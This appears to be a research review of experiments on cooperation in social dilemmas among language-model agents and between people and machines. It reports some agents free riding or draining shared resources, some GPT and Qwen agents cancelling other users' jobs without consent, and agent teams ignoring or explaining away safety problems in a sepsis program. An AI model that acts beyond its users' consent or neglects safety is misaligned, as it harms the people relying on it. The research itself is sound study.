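In GovSim, an early simulated test that Piatti, Jin and colleagues published in 2024, groups of language-model agents repeatedly decided how much to take from a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. Most groups exhausted it. The researchers then prompted agents to consider what would happen if everybody did the same, by telling them that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a specified amount. These agents kept the resource going significantly longer. The prompt gave the agents the result of a calculation as well as a principle, so poor foresight may explain part of the earlier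 failures.

### Do reasoning models free ride more?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with ordinary models in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Before contributing, each copy chose between two groups, one of which let members spend extra tokens afterwards to reward or fine each other. The prompt gave the rules and recent history but no goal. The table counts agents that gave 5 tokens or fewer as free riders.

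| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

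The ordinary models cooperated and gave at least twice as many rewards as fines, whereas people in the experiment this design is based on fined each other more often than they rewarded each other.

All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the other models in many ways besides reasoning. The three o3-mini rows give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in reasoning effort. In those rows, average contributions rose with effort, although the share of free riders was highest at high effort. These results therefore don't show that thinking longer makes a model selfish.

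A larger comparison found no clear difference between reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in six games and scored each model from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the selfish equilibrium. Reasoning versions scored 0.02 higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.11.

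### Groups of up to 256

Querying a model for every move is expensive, so most simulations involve only a few agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instead had each model write a strategy once and turn it into a program. They used three smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and told them to act either for the group or for themselves. The programs then played 20 rounds of three games:

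- a public goods game with a multiplier of 2;
- a collective-risk game, in which everyone gets 2 points if at least half of the players give up 1 point each;
- a commons, in which defectors take twice as much as cooperators. A full stock grows back completely if everyone cooperates, but a single round in which everyone defects destroys it for good.

In a four-player public goods game, Claude's programs cooperated 68% of the time when the prompt favoured the group and 8% when it favoured the agent itself.

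The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users whose agents earned more. The results below show the populations after 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4: agents told to act for the group | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: agents told to act for the group | Groups of 64: welfare |
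|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Commons | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Large groups did worse partly because a contributor to the public good gets back only 1/32 of each token in a group of 64, compared with half in a group of 4. Small groups are also more likely to contain only cooperative agents by chance, and the members of such groups earn so much that others copy them. If half of all users have cooperative agents, about one in 16 groups of 4 will have only cooperative agents, compared with practically no groups of 64.

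The simulated users cared only about payoffs, and their agents were anonymous and could not talk to each other, so the figures illustrate a possible risk in one kind of competition rather than predict what will happen.

Selfish instructions caused only some of the losses. In the commons, groups of 64 Gemini programs written to serve the group reached only about half of the best possible welfare. In the collective-risk game, groups made up entirely of such programs contributed more than necessary, because only half the members needed to contribute.

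### Paying the same whatever the stakes

Some models cooperate regardless of what cooperation achieves. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with another collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

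Each player keeps 20 units if the group splits the target equally and can expect to keep 40(1 − p) if nobody pays, so the group does better by paying only if p is above one half. In an earlier experiment with human players, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

Four of the five models paid roughly the equal share at every positive risk level. Four also paid when the risk was zero. Paying at zero risk protects nobody, so caution doesn't explain it, though it might explain paying at low risk.

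Huynh and colleagues then rewrote the prompt in neutral language. In a further version, they added that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average amount each player paid over the game.

| Model | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
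| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless payments, except Grok's. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the equal share at high risk. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which plan earned more and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their payments stayed almost the same, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

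This rigidity can go unnoticed when all the agents in a group are identical. Six copies of Gemini reached the target every time, because each contributed exactly 2 units per round. When a copy of Qwen replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had contributed nothing extra. Claude's groups contributed slightly more than necessary and could cover the shortfall.

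Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying higher earners. In a population of only six, all playing together, imitation favoured Qwen, which tended to pay least. In a population of 30 that met in random groups of six, it favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Willis and colleagues found that large groups turn selfish, but they increased the number of agents sharing one resource. Huynh and colleagues kept that number at six and increased the number of agents who could meet and copy each other, so the two results are compatible.

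### Draining a shared energy reserve

Agents can also ruin a resource they will need. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of a model share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each copy had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours by day and needed 10 at night, so together they were 11 kilowatt-hours short each round. Each was told to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run. The copies could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

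With S kilowatt-hours in a reserve that can hold K, the amount that grows back each round is

rS(1 − S/K).

The reserve grows fastest when it is half full, at a rate of rK/4, where r is the growth rate and K is the reserve's capacity. The researchers changed only r. With K = 60 and r = 0.733, the maximum growth is 11 kilowatt-hours, just enough to cover the shortage. With r = 0.611, it is 9.17 kilowatt-hours, too little to cover it.

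GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve almost perfectly when regrowth could cover the shortage. At the lowest growth rate, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They could have closed the small gap of 1.83 kilowatt-hours per round if each agent had gone without a little under half a kilowatt-hour a night or bought it from the grid.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what selfish players would do if they planned ahead. With a discount factor of 0.95, such players preserve the reserve, and with 0.90 they drain it about as badly as the models did, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The models behaved as if later rounds mattered little, though they may instead have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to anticipate the other agents.

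More reasoning effort helped Gemini but not GPT or Grok. With low effort, Gemini's reserve was on average 46% below the level at which it regrows fastest, and with high effort it was 10% below.

### Planted cooperators

One simple remedy is to plant a few agents that always cooperate. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups of ten playing a public goods game with a multiplier of 3. The other members were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Without planted cooperators, agents began by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and in the baseline condition this share fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One planted cooperator almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slow rise. Showing everyone's individual contributions had about the same effect as one planted cooperator.

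After ten rounds, each agent played a single round with nine strangers and no planted cooperators. Agents from the more cooperative groups did not give significantly more in that round than the rest. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception. It gave more if its earlier group had two planted cooperators and visible contributions.

This is weak evidence about lasting change, because a model's weights stay fixed while it plays. It can retain what it learns only in the text it carries forward, and these agents kept only a summary of their beliefs. The planted cooperators improved the group's behaviour while they were present, which may be enough for a designer who can keep them there.

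Hu and colleagues also argue that planted cooperators made the others less willing to cooperate, because agents gave less relative to what they expected from the group. But that gap can widen without any change in motives. On the average line for the Zurich students, someone who expects others to give 8 tokens gives 4.4, which is 3.6 less, and someone who expects 12 gives 6.1, which is 5.9 less. The gap grows only because expectations rise, since both people follow the same rule.

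### Why the studies disagree

Some of these models contribute a fair share even when doing so is pointless, while the recent models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment defected in nearly every game. Much of the difference probably comes from the stated goal. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, while the original prompt in the collective-risk game left the goal open.

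Wording also affects how much agents pay, but the effect varies by model. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, while Gemini's stayed at 20. Another rewording, which kept the rules and the hint, cut Grok's payment from 35.1 to 20.6.

Short games can miss failures that develop slowly. In the energy experiment at the lowest growth rate, at least 93% of the electricity that agents had to buy from the grid was bought in the second half of the run, so a twelve-round test would have given much better results. The memory curse that Liu and colleagues found also takes time to build up. A model that does well with copies of itself may also fail with one different partner, as Gemini did.

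It is harder to tell how model generation affects cooperation because most of these studies used their own games and prompts. The reasoning models from 2025 that free-rode are now old, and the later comparison by Kumar and colleagues used other models and other games. Researchers would need to run old and new reasoning models through the same test to find out whether they have become more cooperative.

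### When crowding helps nobody

A group in a social dilemma fails because of its members' motives, and a contract or a change in reward can help. Agents can also fail to coordinate, which means they don't find the right combination of actions even though it would leave them all better off, or at least no worse off.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives an example of the second kind. Each agent had a job to finish and chose between two simulated servers. At the last decision in one test, nine jobs remained. Server A could process six of them and server B two. All the agents saw a record showing that A, which had been down, was working again.

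In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 in which agents also knew that a recovery would last, all nine agents chose A, so B went unused and six jobs were finished instead of eight. This choice worked against each agent's own interest, because an agent that moved to B would have been certain to finish its job, while at A its chance was six in nine.

The agents had identical prompts and tended to make identical choices. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number, without saying what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents given different numbers spread out more across the servers and finished more jobs than agents all given the same number. Each model's overall preference between the servers hardly changed.

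### An agent for every user

In practice, agents will often have different users and incomplete information as well. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. They built 77 scenarios in four environments:

- researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs;
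- programmers each want a change merged into shared software before a deadline;
- urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- personal assistants arrange a shared food order or a group booking.

The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could send each other messages. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up that slot also got a new one.

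| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

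Many agents sharing the computing budget did nothing at all, and greed was not the main problem. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also spent tokens on work they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, but episodes where this happened usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. Adding an agent that told the others what to prioritise improved results at every team size. When its instructions were to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

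The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing every user's request, which can matter a lot. In the clinic experiment, when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's separate agents succeeded 92.8% of the time and its coordinator 96.8%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the separate agents succeeded 56.9% of the time and the coordinator 92.6%.

Missing information explains less of the gap for Opus 5. When the facts were scattered, some agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the cases Opus 5 missed. Its agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams that could not send messages did better than teams that could (81.0% against 69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. With firmer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what they heard, the messaging teams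 reached 95.3%, which was higher than the coordinator's score.

The personal assistants often placed an order or booking before seeing the special request. In at least 94% of the team episodes that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request, but the message had reached that agent's context in only 47% to 67%. Agents honoured the request much more often when they had seen it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% of the Opus 5 episodes then succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the rule. Letting only one lead agent check out made almost no difference.

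### Teams that share a goal

Agents that share a goal can still neglect it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two programming tasks and ten consulting tasks, using five Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

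Each agent or team had to choose between safety and cost, because it could not both catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients and stay within the budget. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so catching 27 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14 patients, and so at most half of those with sepsis.

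In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and no more than about 5 for the other two models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a tendency to leave problems to others, which psychologists have studied in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. When they did find a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. It is often sensible for an agent to stick to its assigned part, but here no agent was left in charge of the result.

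The researchers tried several remedies on the sepsis task.

| Change to the team | Effect on the safety gap |
|---|---|
| Coders, the manager or separate reviewers check each part | Did not close it |
| The same checks, with instructions to look for safety problems | Did not close it |
| Every coder is responsible for the safety of the whole program | Did not close it |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close it |
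| Everyone can use a group chat | Helped partly with two models |
| The manager writes a document on the safety requirements | Helped a little, inconsistently |
| One coder becomes safety lead and may change any part | Worked well with three of the five models |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Closed it reliably |

Assigning responsibility often worked when one agent had it, but not when all of them did. This fits the explanation, because a coder that shares the duty with seven others can still leave the problem to them.

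The single agent is a debatable standard for judging the teams, because the two goals conflict and the teams' programs saved money. Srinivasan and colleagues chose it because a single agent sees the whole task and makes the choice itself. They took both programming tasks from earlier work that had found a gap, so gaps of this size may not be typical.

### Do games predict how agents work together?

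Games are much cheaper to run than work-like tasks. To test whether games could substitute for such tasks, Kumar and colleagues had the same 41 models write scientific reports. Four small teams of agents worked in sequence on data about ecology, sensor faults, medical markers or geography, and drew their computation from a shared budget. Another language model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

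The table shows how behaviour in each game relates to these scores, after adjusting for model size and general ability. A plus means that models which did more of the behaviour wrote better reports on that measure.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives more to its own group's pool in a public goods game | − | + | − |
| Gives more in a collective-risk game | + | + | − |
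| Takes more from a commons | − | + | Unclear |
| Takes more from a commons when members can fine each other | + | − | + |
| Makes more effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | + | − | − |
| Withdraws more from a shared pool in the O-ring game | − | − | − |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles predict team performance. The profiles are somewhat informative, but their associations with performance are too mixed in direction to say that more cooperative models make better teammates. Models that give more in the public goods game tend to write reports that score higher on quality but lower on accuracy and completeness.

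The O-ring game is the only one whose results go in the same direction on all three measures, and withdrawing there is not simply greedy, because players pay for what they withdraw and use it to raise the quality of their group's product. By the paper's formula, if ten players in two groups of five all withdraw the same whole number of units, the project fails when they take 5 each and succeeds when they take 6. Taking fewer than 6 can be free riding, while taking more is wasteful.

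The analysis also covers eleven traits but only 41 models. It treats repeated runs of a model as separate evidence and does not account for other differences between the models, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

How a language model plays one social dilemma seems to predict how it plays another better than standard preference tests do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated how much weight models put on their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from the preference tests did not consistently predict play in three social dilemmas. A description fitted to play in one dilemma, which also allowed for poor planning and random choices, helped predict play in the others.

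Results from one work-like task may not carry over to another either. Of the five models Srinivasan and colleagues tested, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another.

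## Do people cooperate more or less when machines act with them or for them?

A machine can act for a person in a social dilemma, as a self-driving car or a bidding program might, or it can be the other player. People cooperated more than usual in some experiments and less in others, depending largely on how precisely they had to instruct the machine and whether exploiting a machine had bad consequences for them later.

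### Programming a car before the journey

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019) that people cooperated more when they programmed a car in advance than when they drove it themselves. Their five experiments had 1,225 participants in total.

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played online in groups of four. Each player decided whether to turn on the air conditioning in a simulated car when it stopped. Turning it on made them more comfortable but wasted energy. Half decided when the car stopped, and half programmed the car beforehand. The players faced the decision ten times and could not talk to each other. Those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, whether they rated themselves as selfish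 or selfless.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) reports that the researchers had expected people to be more selfish when programming machines, not less, because earlier work suggested that people become more selfish when they act through human representatives. They attribute the result to programming making short-term selfish rewards less salient. For example, a driver in a hot car wants to cool down now, while someone writing a rule for later has more reason to think about the whole group.

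Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports four other experiments that tested this explanation and its limits. The second experiment supported the idea that short-term rewards had become less salient. In the third, people could reprogram their cars during the game and still cooperated more, so the effect doesn't depend on locking them into their first program. In the fourth, people adjusted their programs to how the others behaved. The fifth found the same effect in an abstract dilemma without cars.

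The machine itself may not matter much. In a related study of fairness, de Melo found similar results when participants had no agent to program and instead stated in advance what they would do in each situation.

### Delegates in a collective-risk game

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues tested delegation in the game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models. Six players again start with 40 units each and pay into a shared pool. In this version, if they miss the target, they have a 90% chance of losing what they have left.

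Some participants picked one of five ready-made agents, labelled only by letters. Three always paid the same amount each round (0, 2 or 4). A fourth paid only if the other players had paid at least 10 in total in the last round, and the fifth only if they had paid 10 or less. A second group of participants configured their own agents by choosing the first payment, a threshold, and the payments to make when the others were above, at or below that threshold. Nobody could change an agent once the game had started.

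| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Six ready-made agents | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Six agents that participants had configured | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three configured agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The all-agent groups did better, but the numbers are small. Together they succeeded in 20 of 23 cases, and chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large about one time in six. Also, the all-human groups came from an earlier experiment.

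How people configured their agents is more informative than the success rates. Only 8% configured an agent that never paid. The most common choices were an agent that paid more when the others had paid too little (41%) and one that paid 2 every time (31%). Fernández Domingos and colleagues think that an agent's owner can't give in to temptation halfway through or stop paying out of anger at a free rider.

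People gave the agents little credit. In mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed slightly more. Most participants who had used an agent said they would rather play for themselves next time.

A larger experiment found a disadvantage of fixed plans. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) had 460 people play in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk. Some could pay 0, 2 or 4 per round, and others could pay any whole number from 0 to 4. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that delegated to programmed agents reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves.

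This happened even though delegating groups, with three contribution amounts to choose from, put an average of 92 units into the pool in the first game, significantly more than groups without agents. But their totals varied widely. Some groups contributed far more than they needed to, while others just missed the target, and no owner could step in during the last round to make up the difference. With five amounts to choose from, people playing for themselves succeeded 91% of the time and delegating groups only about half the time.

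Narrowly missing the target is the worst result in this game. At a 50% risk, a player can expect to keep 20 units whether the group pays in full or pays nothing. If the group falls just short, a player who has paid almost a full share can expect to keep only about 10.

Participants then played an unannounced second game with the same group. Delegators whose group had failed the first game raised their contributions. Without agents, groups that had failed contributed less in the second game than groups that had succeeded, and were less likely to reach the target. Reprogramming agents between games may therefore let people benefit from planning ahead and still correct their mistakes.

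### Letting the machine do the cheating

Delegation can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating was profitable. People requested more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do, for example when they could set it a general goal.

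This helps explain why the experiments on cars and collective risk turned out differently. A participant who wanted a free-riding agent had to set each of its payments or pick an agent that behaved that way, whereas someone who tells a machine to maximise profit can get a dishonest result without having asked for one. The incentives also differ. In the collective-risk game, a cooperative agent helps protect its owner's savings, but in the cheating tasks honesty only costs the owner money.

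Delegation to other people has similar effects. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe experiments in which participants picked someone to divide money for them and tended to pick whoever gave the least away, which let them keep the money and shift the blame. In other studies, people who designed programs to negotiate or trade made them more selfish than people usually are when they bargain directly. People generally instruct language-model agents by describing a goal, which is more like how participants gave instructions in the cheating experiments than like filling in a table of payments.

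Delegation also affects how other players behave. In Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues' *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants in social games could sometimes let a language model decide for them. Partners who knew the model was deciding were less trusting, fair and cooperative, and everyone ended up worse off, as Petrova (2026) describes in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*.

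The partners seem to have objected to the machine rather than to the person's decision to use it. They scored 0.53 on a scale of prosocial behaviour when the person had chosen to delegate and 0.55 when the model had taken over at random, a difference too small to be meaningful.

When partners couldn't tell whether a person or an AI was deciding, payoffs were about the same as between people who knew they were dealing with each other. Participants delegated 41% of their decisions under these conditions. People therefore had a reason to hide their use of AI, since secrecy avoided the loss. But uncertainty can also reduce cooperation. In another public goods experiment, people who could not use AI themselves cooperated less when they knew that others in their group might consult it.

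### Machines that drive only part of the way

A machine may also take over only some of a person's choices. In Shirado et al. (2023), *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, 300 people played a game of chicken in pairs. Each person remotely drove a small robotic car towards their partner's, and one of them had to give way.

Automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way, and being able to talk helped pairs make mutual concessions. Automatic steering made drivers less willing to give way. When the cars avoided each other without the drivers' help, pairs did not develop the habit of taking turns, and each driver simply took the fastest route. Automatic braking prevents a crash but leaves the two drivers to work out who goes first, while automatic steering removes the need to work that out and so gives them no occasion to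 reciprocate.

*Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado et al., 2025), a follow-up with 240 people, compared physical cars with virtual ones. Drivers reciprocated more when the cars were real, but AI assistance again made them more self-centred.

### A program that makes offers and keeps them

When the other player is a machine, people have to decide whether to trust it and whether to treat it well. In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tried to build a program that could get people to cooperate in games it had not been designed for. Of the 25 existing algorithms they first compared, the best, S++, worked well with other programs but did not reliably establish cooperation with people. The researchers suspected this was because it could not send messages, so they added simple ones and called the new version S#.

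S# works as follows:

1. From the rules of the game, it calculates a set of strategies, including some that offer a fair deal and punish a partner who breaks it.
2. It estimates the best payoff each strategy could achieve and drops those that fall below its current aspiration, the average payoff it treats as achievable.
3. Among the rest, it prefers strategies that fit the plan its partner last proposed.
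4. It follows one strategy for several rounds and sends messages that match it, drawn from a list of 19 types of statement.
5. It adjusts its aspiration to the payoff it has received and chooses again.

In the final study, 66 people played chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns, either with each other or with S#. Neither kind of pair cooperated often without messages, but mutual cooperation doubled in both when the players could send them. S# used threats and complaints more than people did, and praise less.

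Two copies of S# did considerably better than two people. Once a pair was cooperating, S# rarely stopped, whereas many people tried to exploit their partner and almost always did worse as a result. A sizeable share of people also didn't do what they had said they would. S#'s actions usually matched its messages, because the messages came from the strategy it was following. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if people had behaved like S# in these two respects.

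However, participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a program, and many guessed wrong. In 2019 Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko, a member of the same team, and others reported that people cooperated much less when they knew they were playing with a machine.

### Trusting machines and exploiting them

The evidence suggests that people who cooperate less with machines do so more out of greed than out of fear that the machine will let them down. *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a statement from LMU Munich about a 2021 study, reports that people trusted artificial partners to cooperate as much as they trusted human ones, but betrayed them much more often and felt less guilty about it.

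Researchers call this gap the machine penalty, and it varies between cultures. In a later comparison, Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while people in Japan treated the two alike and felt much the same about exploiting either. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, a meta-analysis with 5,778 participants, also found a small penalty on the road, where people drive about a fifth of a standard deviation less cooperatively around autonomous vehicles than around human drivers.

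Exploiting a machine isn't always selfish in the usual sense, because if nobody receives the machine's points, defecting against it takes nothing from any person. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that studies differ widely in who gets these points and what participants know about it. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants cared much more about a machine's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a person would receive it.

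People can still cooperate less with a machine when it acts for a person. In *Exploiting the machine* (2025), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues had people play prisoner's dilemmas with other people or with artificial agents that acted for a person. In games played once, participants were equally likely to cooperate with either. When the game was repeated a limited number of times, they were less likely to cooperate with the agents.

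Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also asked participants what they expected their partner to do, so they could separate people who defected out of distrust from people who expected cooperation and defected anyway. The second kind was more common with artificial partners. In the caps game, Rose would expect to get Bill's cap and still keep her own. Reassuring her that the machine is friendly would not get her to cooperate, but a credible threat of retaliation might.

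### Partners that can hold a conversation

Language models can negotiate in ordinary language, which S# could not. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most of them played with GPT-5.2 and knew that it was an AI. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and there was an 80% chance of another round after each one. A player choosing between the grim trigger and always defecting does better with the grim trigger if there is at least a 27% chance that the partner has chosen it too.

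| Partner | When they could chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Never | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

People got nearly the full benefit of talking with GPT-5.2 from one conversation. In an earlier experiment between people, chatting before every round had brought further gains, because partners could repair an agreement after somebody broke it. There was little to repair with GPT-5.2, which cooperated at the start of at least nine out of ten games. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

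People cooperated slightly more with GPT-5.2 than with each other, but the difference was borderline, and by the last three games it could have been chance. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there is no machine penalty once people can talk. But the experiment had no human pairs who played in silence, so we can't tell whether talking removed a penalty or whether these participants would have treated GPT-5.2 like a person even without talking.

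Participants also seemed to follow different strategies with human partners than with GPT-5.2. When they could chat every round, tit-for-tat was the best fit for 40% of participants with a human partner and none with GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation was the best fit for 15% with a human partner and 40% with GPT-5.2. The difference is hard to interpret because the two strategies produce the same behavior as long as both players cooperate.

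GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, so it usually retaliated against people who exploited it. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested partners that could not retaliate, because the 1,152 participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds. Partners exchanged messages before choosing. Each language model had one of three personalities. A *cooperative* agent tried to help its partner, a *selfish* agent looked after itself, and a *fair* agent balanced its own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for its own.

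Participants who knew they were dealing with a machine cooperated with fair agents about as often as other participants did with people. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, even though these agents almost always cooperated and kept their promises. With selfish agents, they cooperated about one standard deviation less.

This matches the earlier evidence that people exploit machines they expect to cooperate. People broke more promises even to the fair agents than to each other, but they also reached more agreements with them, and overall cooperation was about equal.

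It is less clear why the fair agents did better than the cooperative ones. Fair agents occasionally broke their promises, and people cooperated most with agents that did so. But agents with different rates of promise-breaking also differed in how they talked and how selfish they seemed, so we can't say that breaking promises occasionally improves cooperation. The best predictor of participants' choices was what they believed others in their position were doing. People who met fair agents thought that most others cooperated, while those who met cooperative agents were split. However, participants reported these beliefs afterwards, and people who have cooperated may assume that others did too.

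### Machines that always contribute, obey or copy

If enough machines join human groups, their behaviour could also change which human habits succeed. Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated this in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. Simulated people, each with a fixed probability of contributing, play public goods games in small groups, and machines replace some of their partners. People who earn more leave more descendants, who inherit their probability of contributing with occasional random changes. The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* describes 100 runs of 10,000 generations for each of three rules about the machines.

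To see what each rule does, suppose one person plays the earlier public goods game with three machines. Each player has 20 tokens, and the multiplier is 1.6.

| Rule for the machines | Payoff if the person contributes | Payoff if the person free rides |
|---|---|---|
| They always contribute | 32 | 44 |
| They do what the person tells them: contribute | 32 | 44 |
| They do what the person tells them: hold back | 8 | 20 |
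| They copy the person | 32 | 20 |

Machines that always contribute make the person richer, but contributing still costs the person 12 tokens, the same as in a group of humans. In the simulation, people's own cooperation did not change.

A person who controls the machines earns the most, 44, by making them contribute while personally holding back. The simulated people evolved to do this.

Copying machines weaken the incentive to free ride, even when some partners are human, because a person who free rides also loses the machines' contributions. With m copying machines in a group of N, a person earns more by contributing than by free riding if the multiplier is above N/(m + 1). In a group of four, that threshold drops from 4 without machines to 2 with one and 1.33 with two, so two machines are enough at a multiplier of 1.6. In the simulation, cooperation became easier to sustain as copying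 machines became more common.

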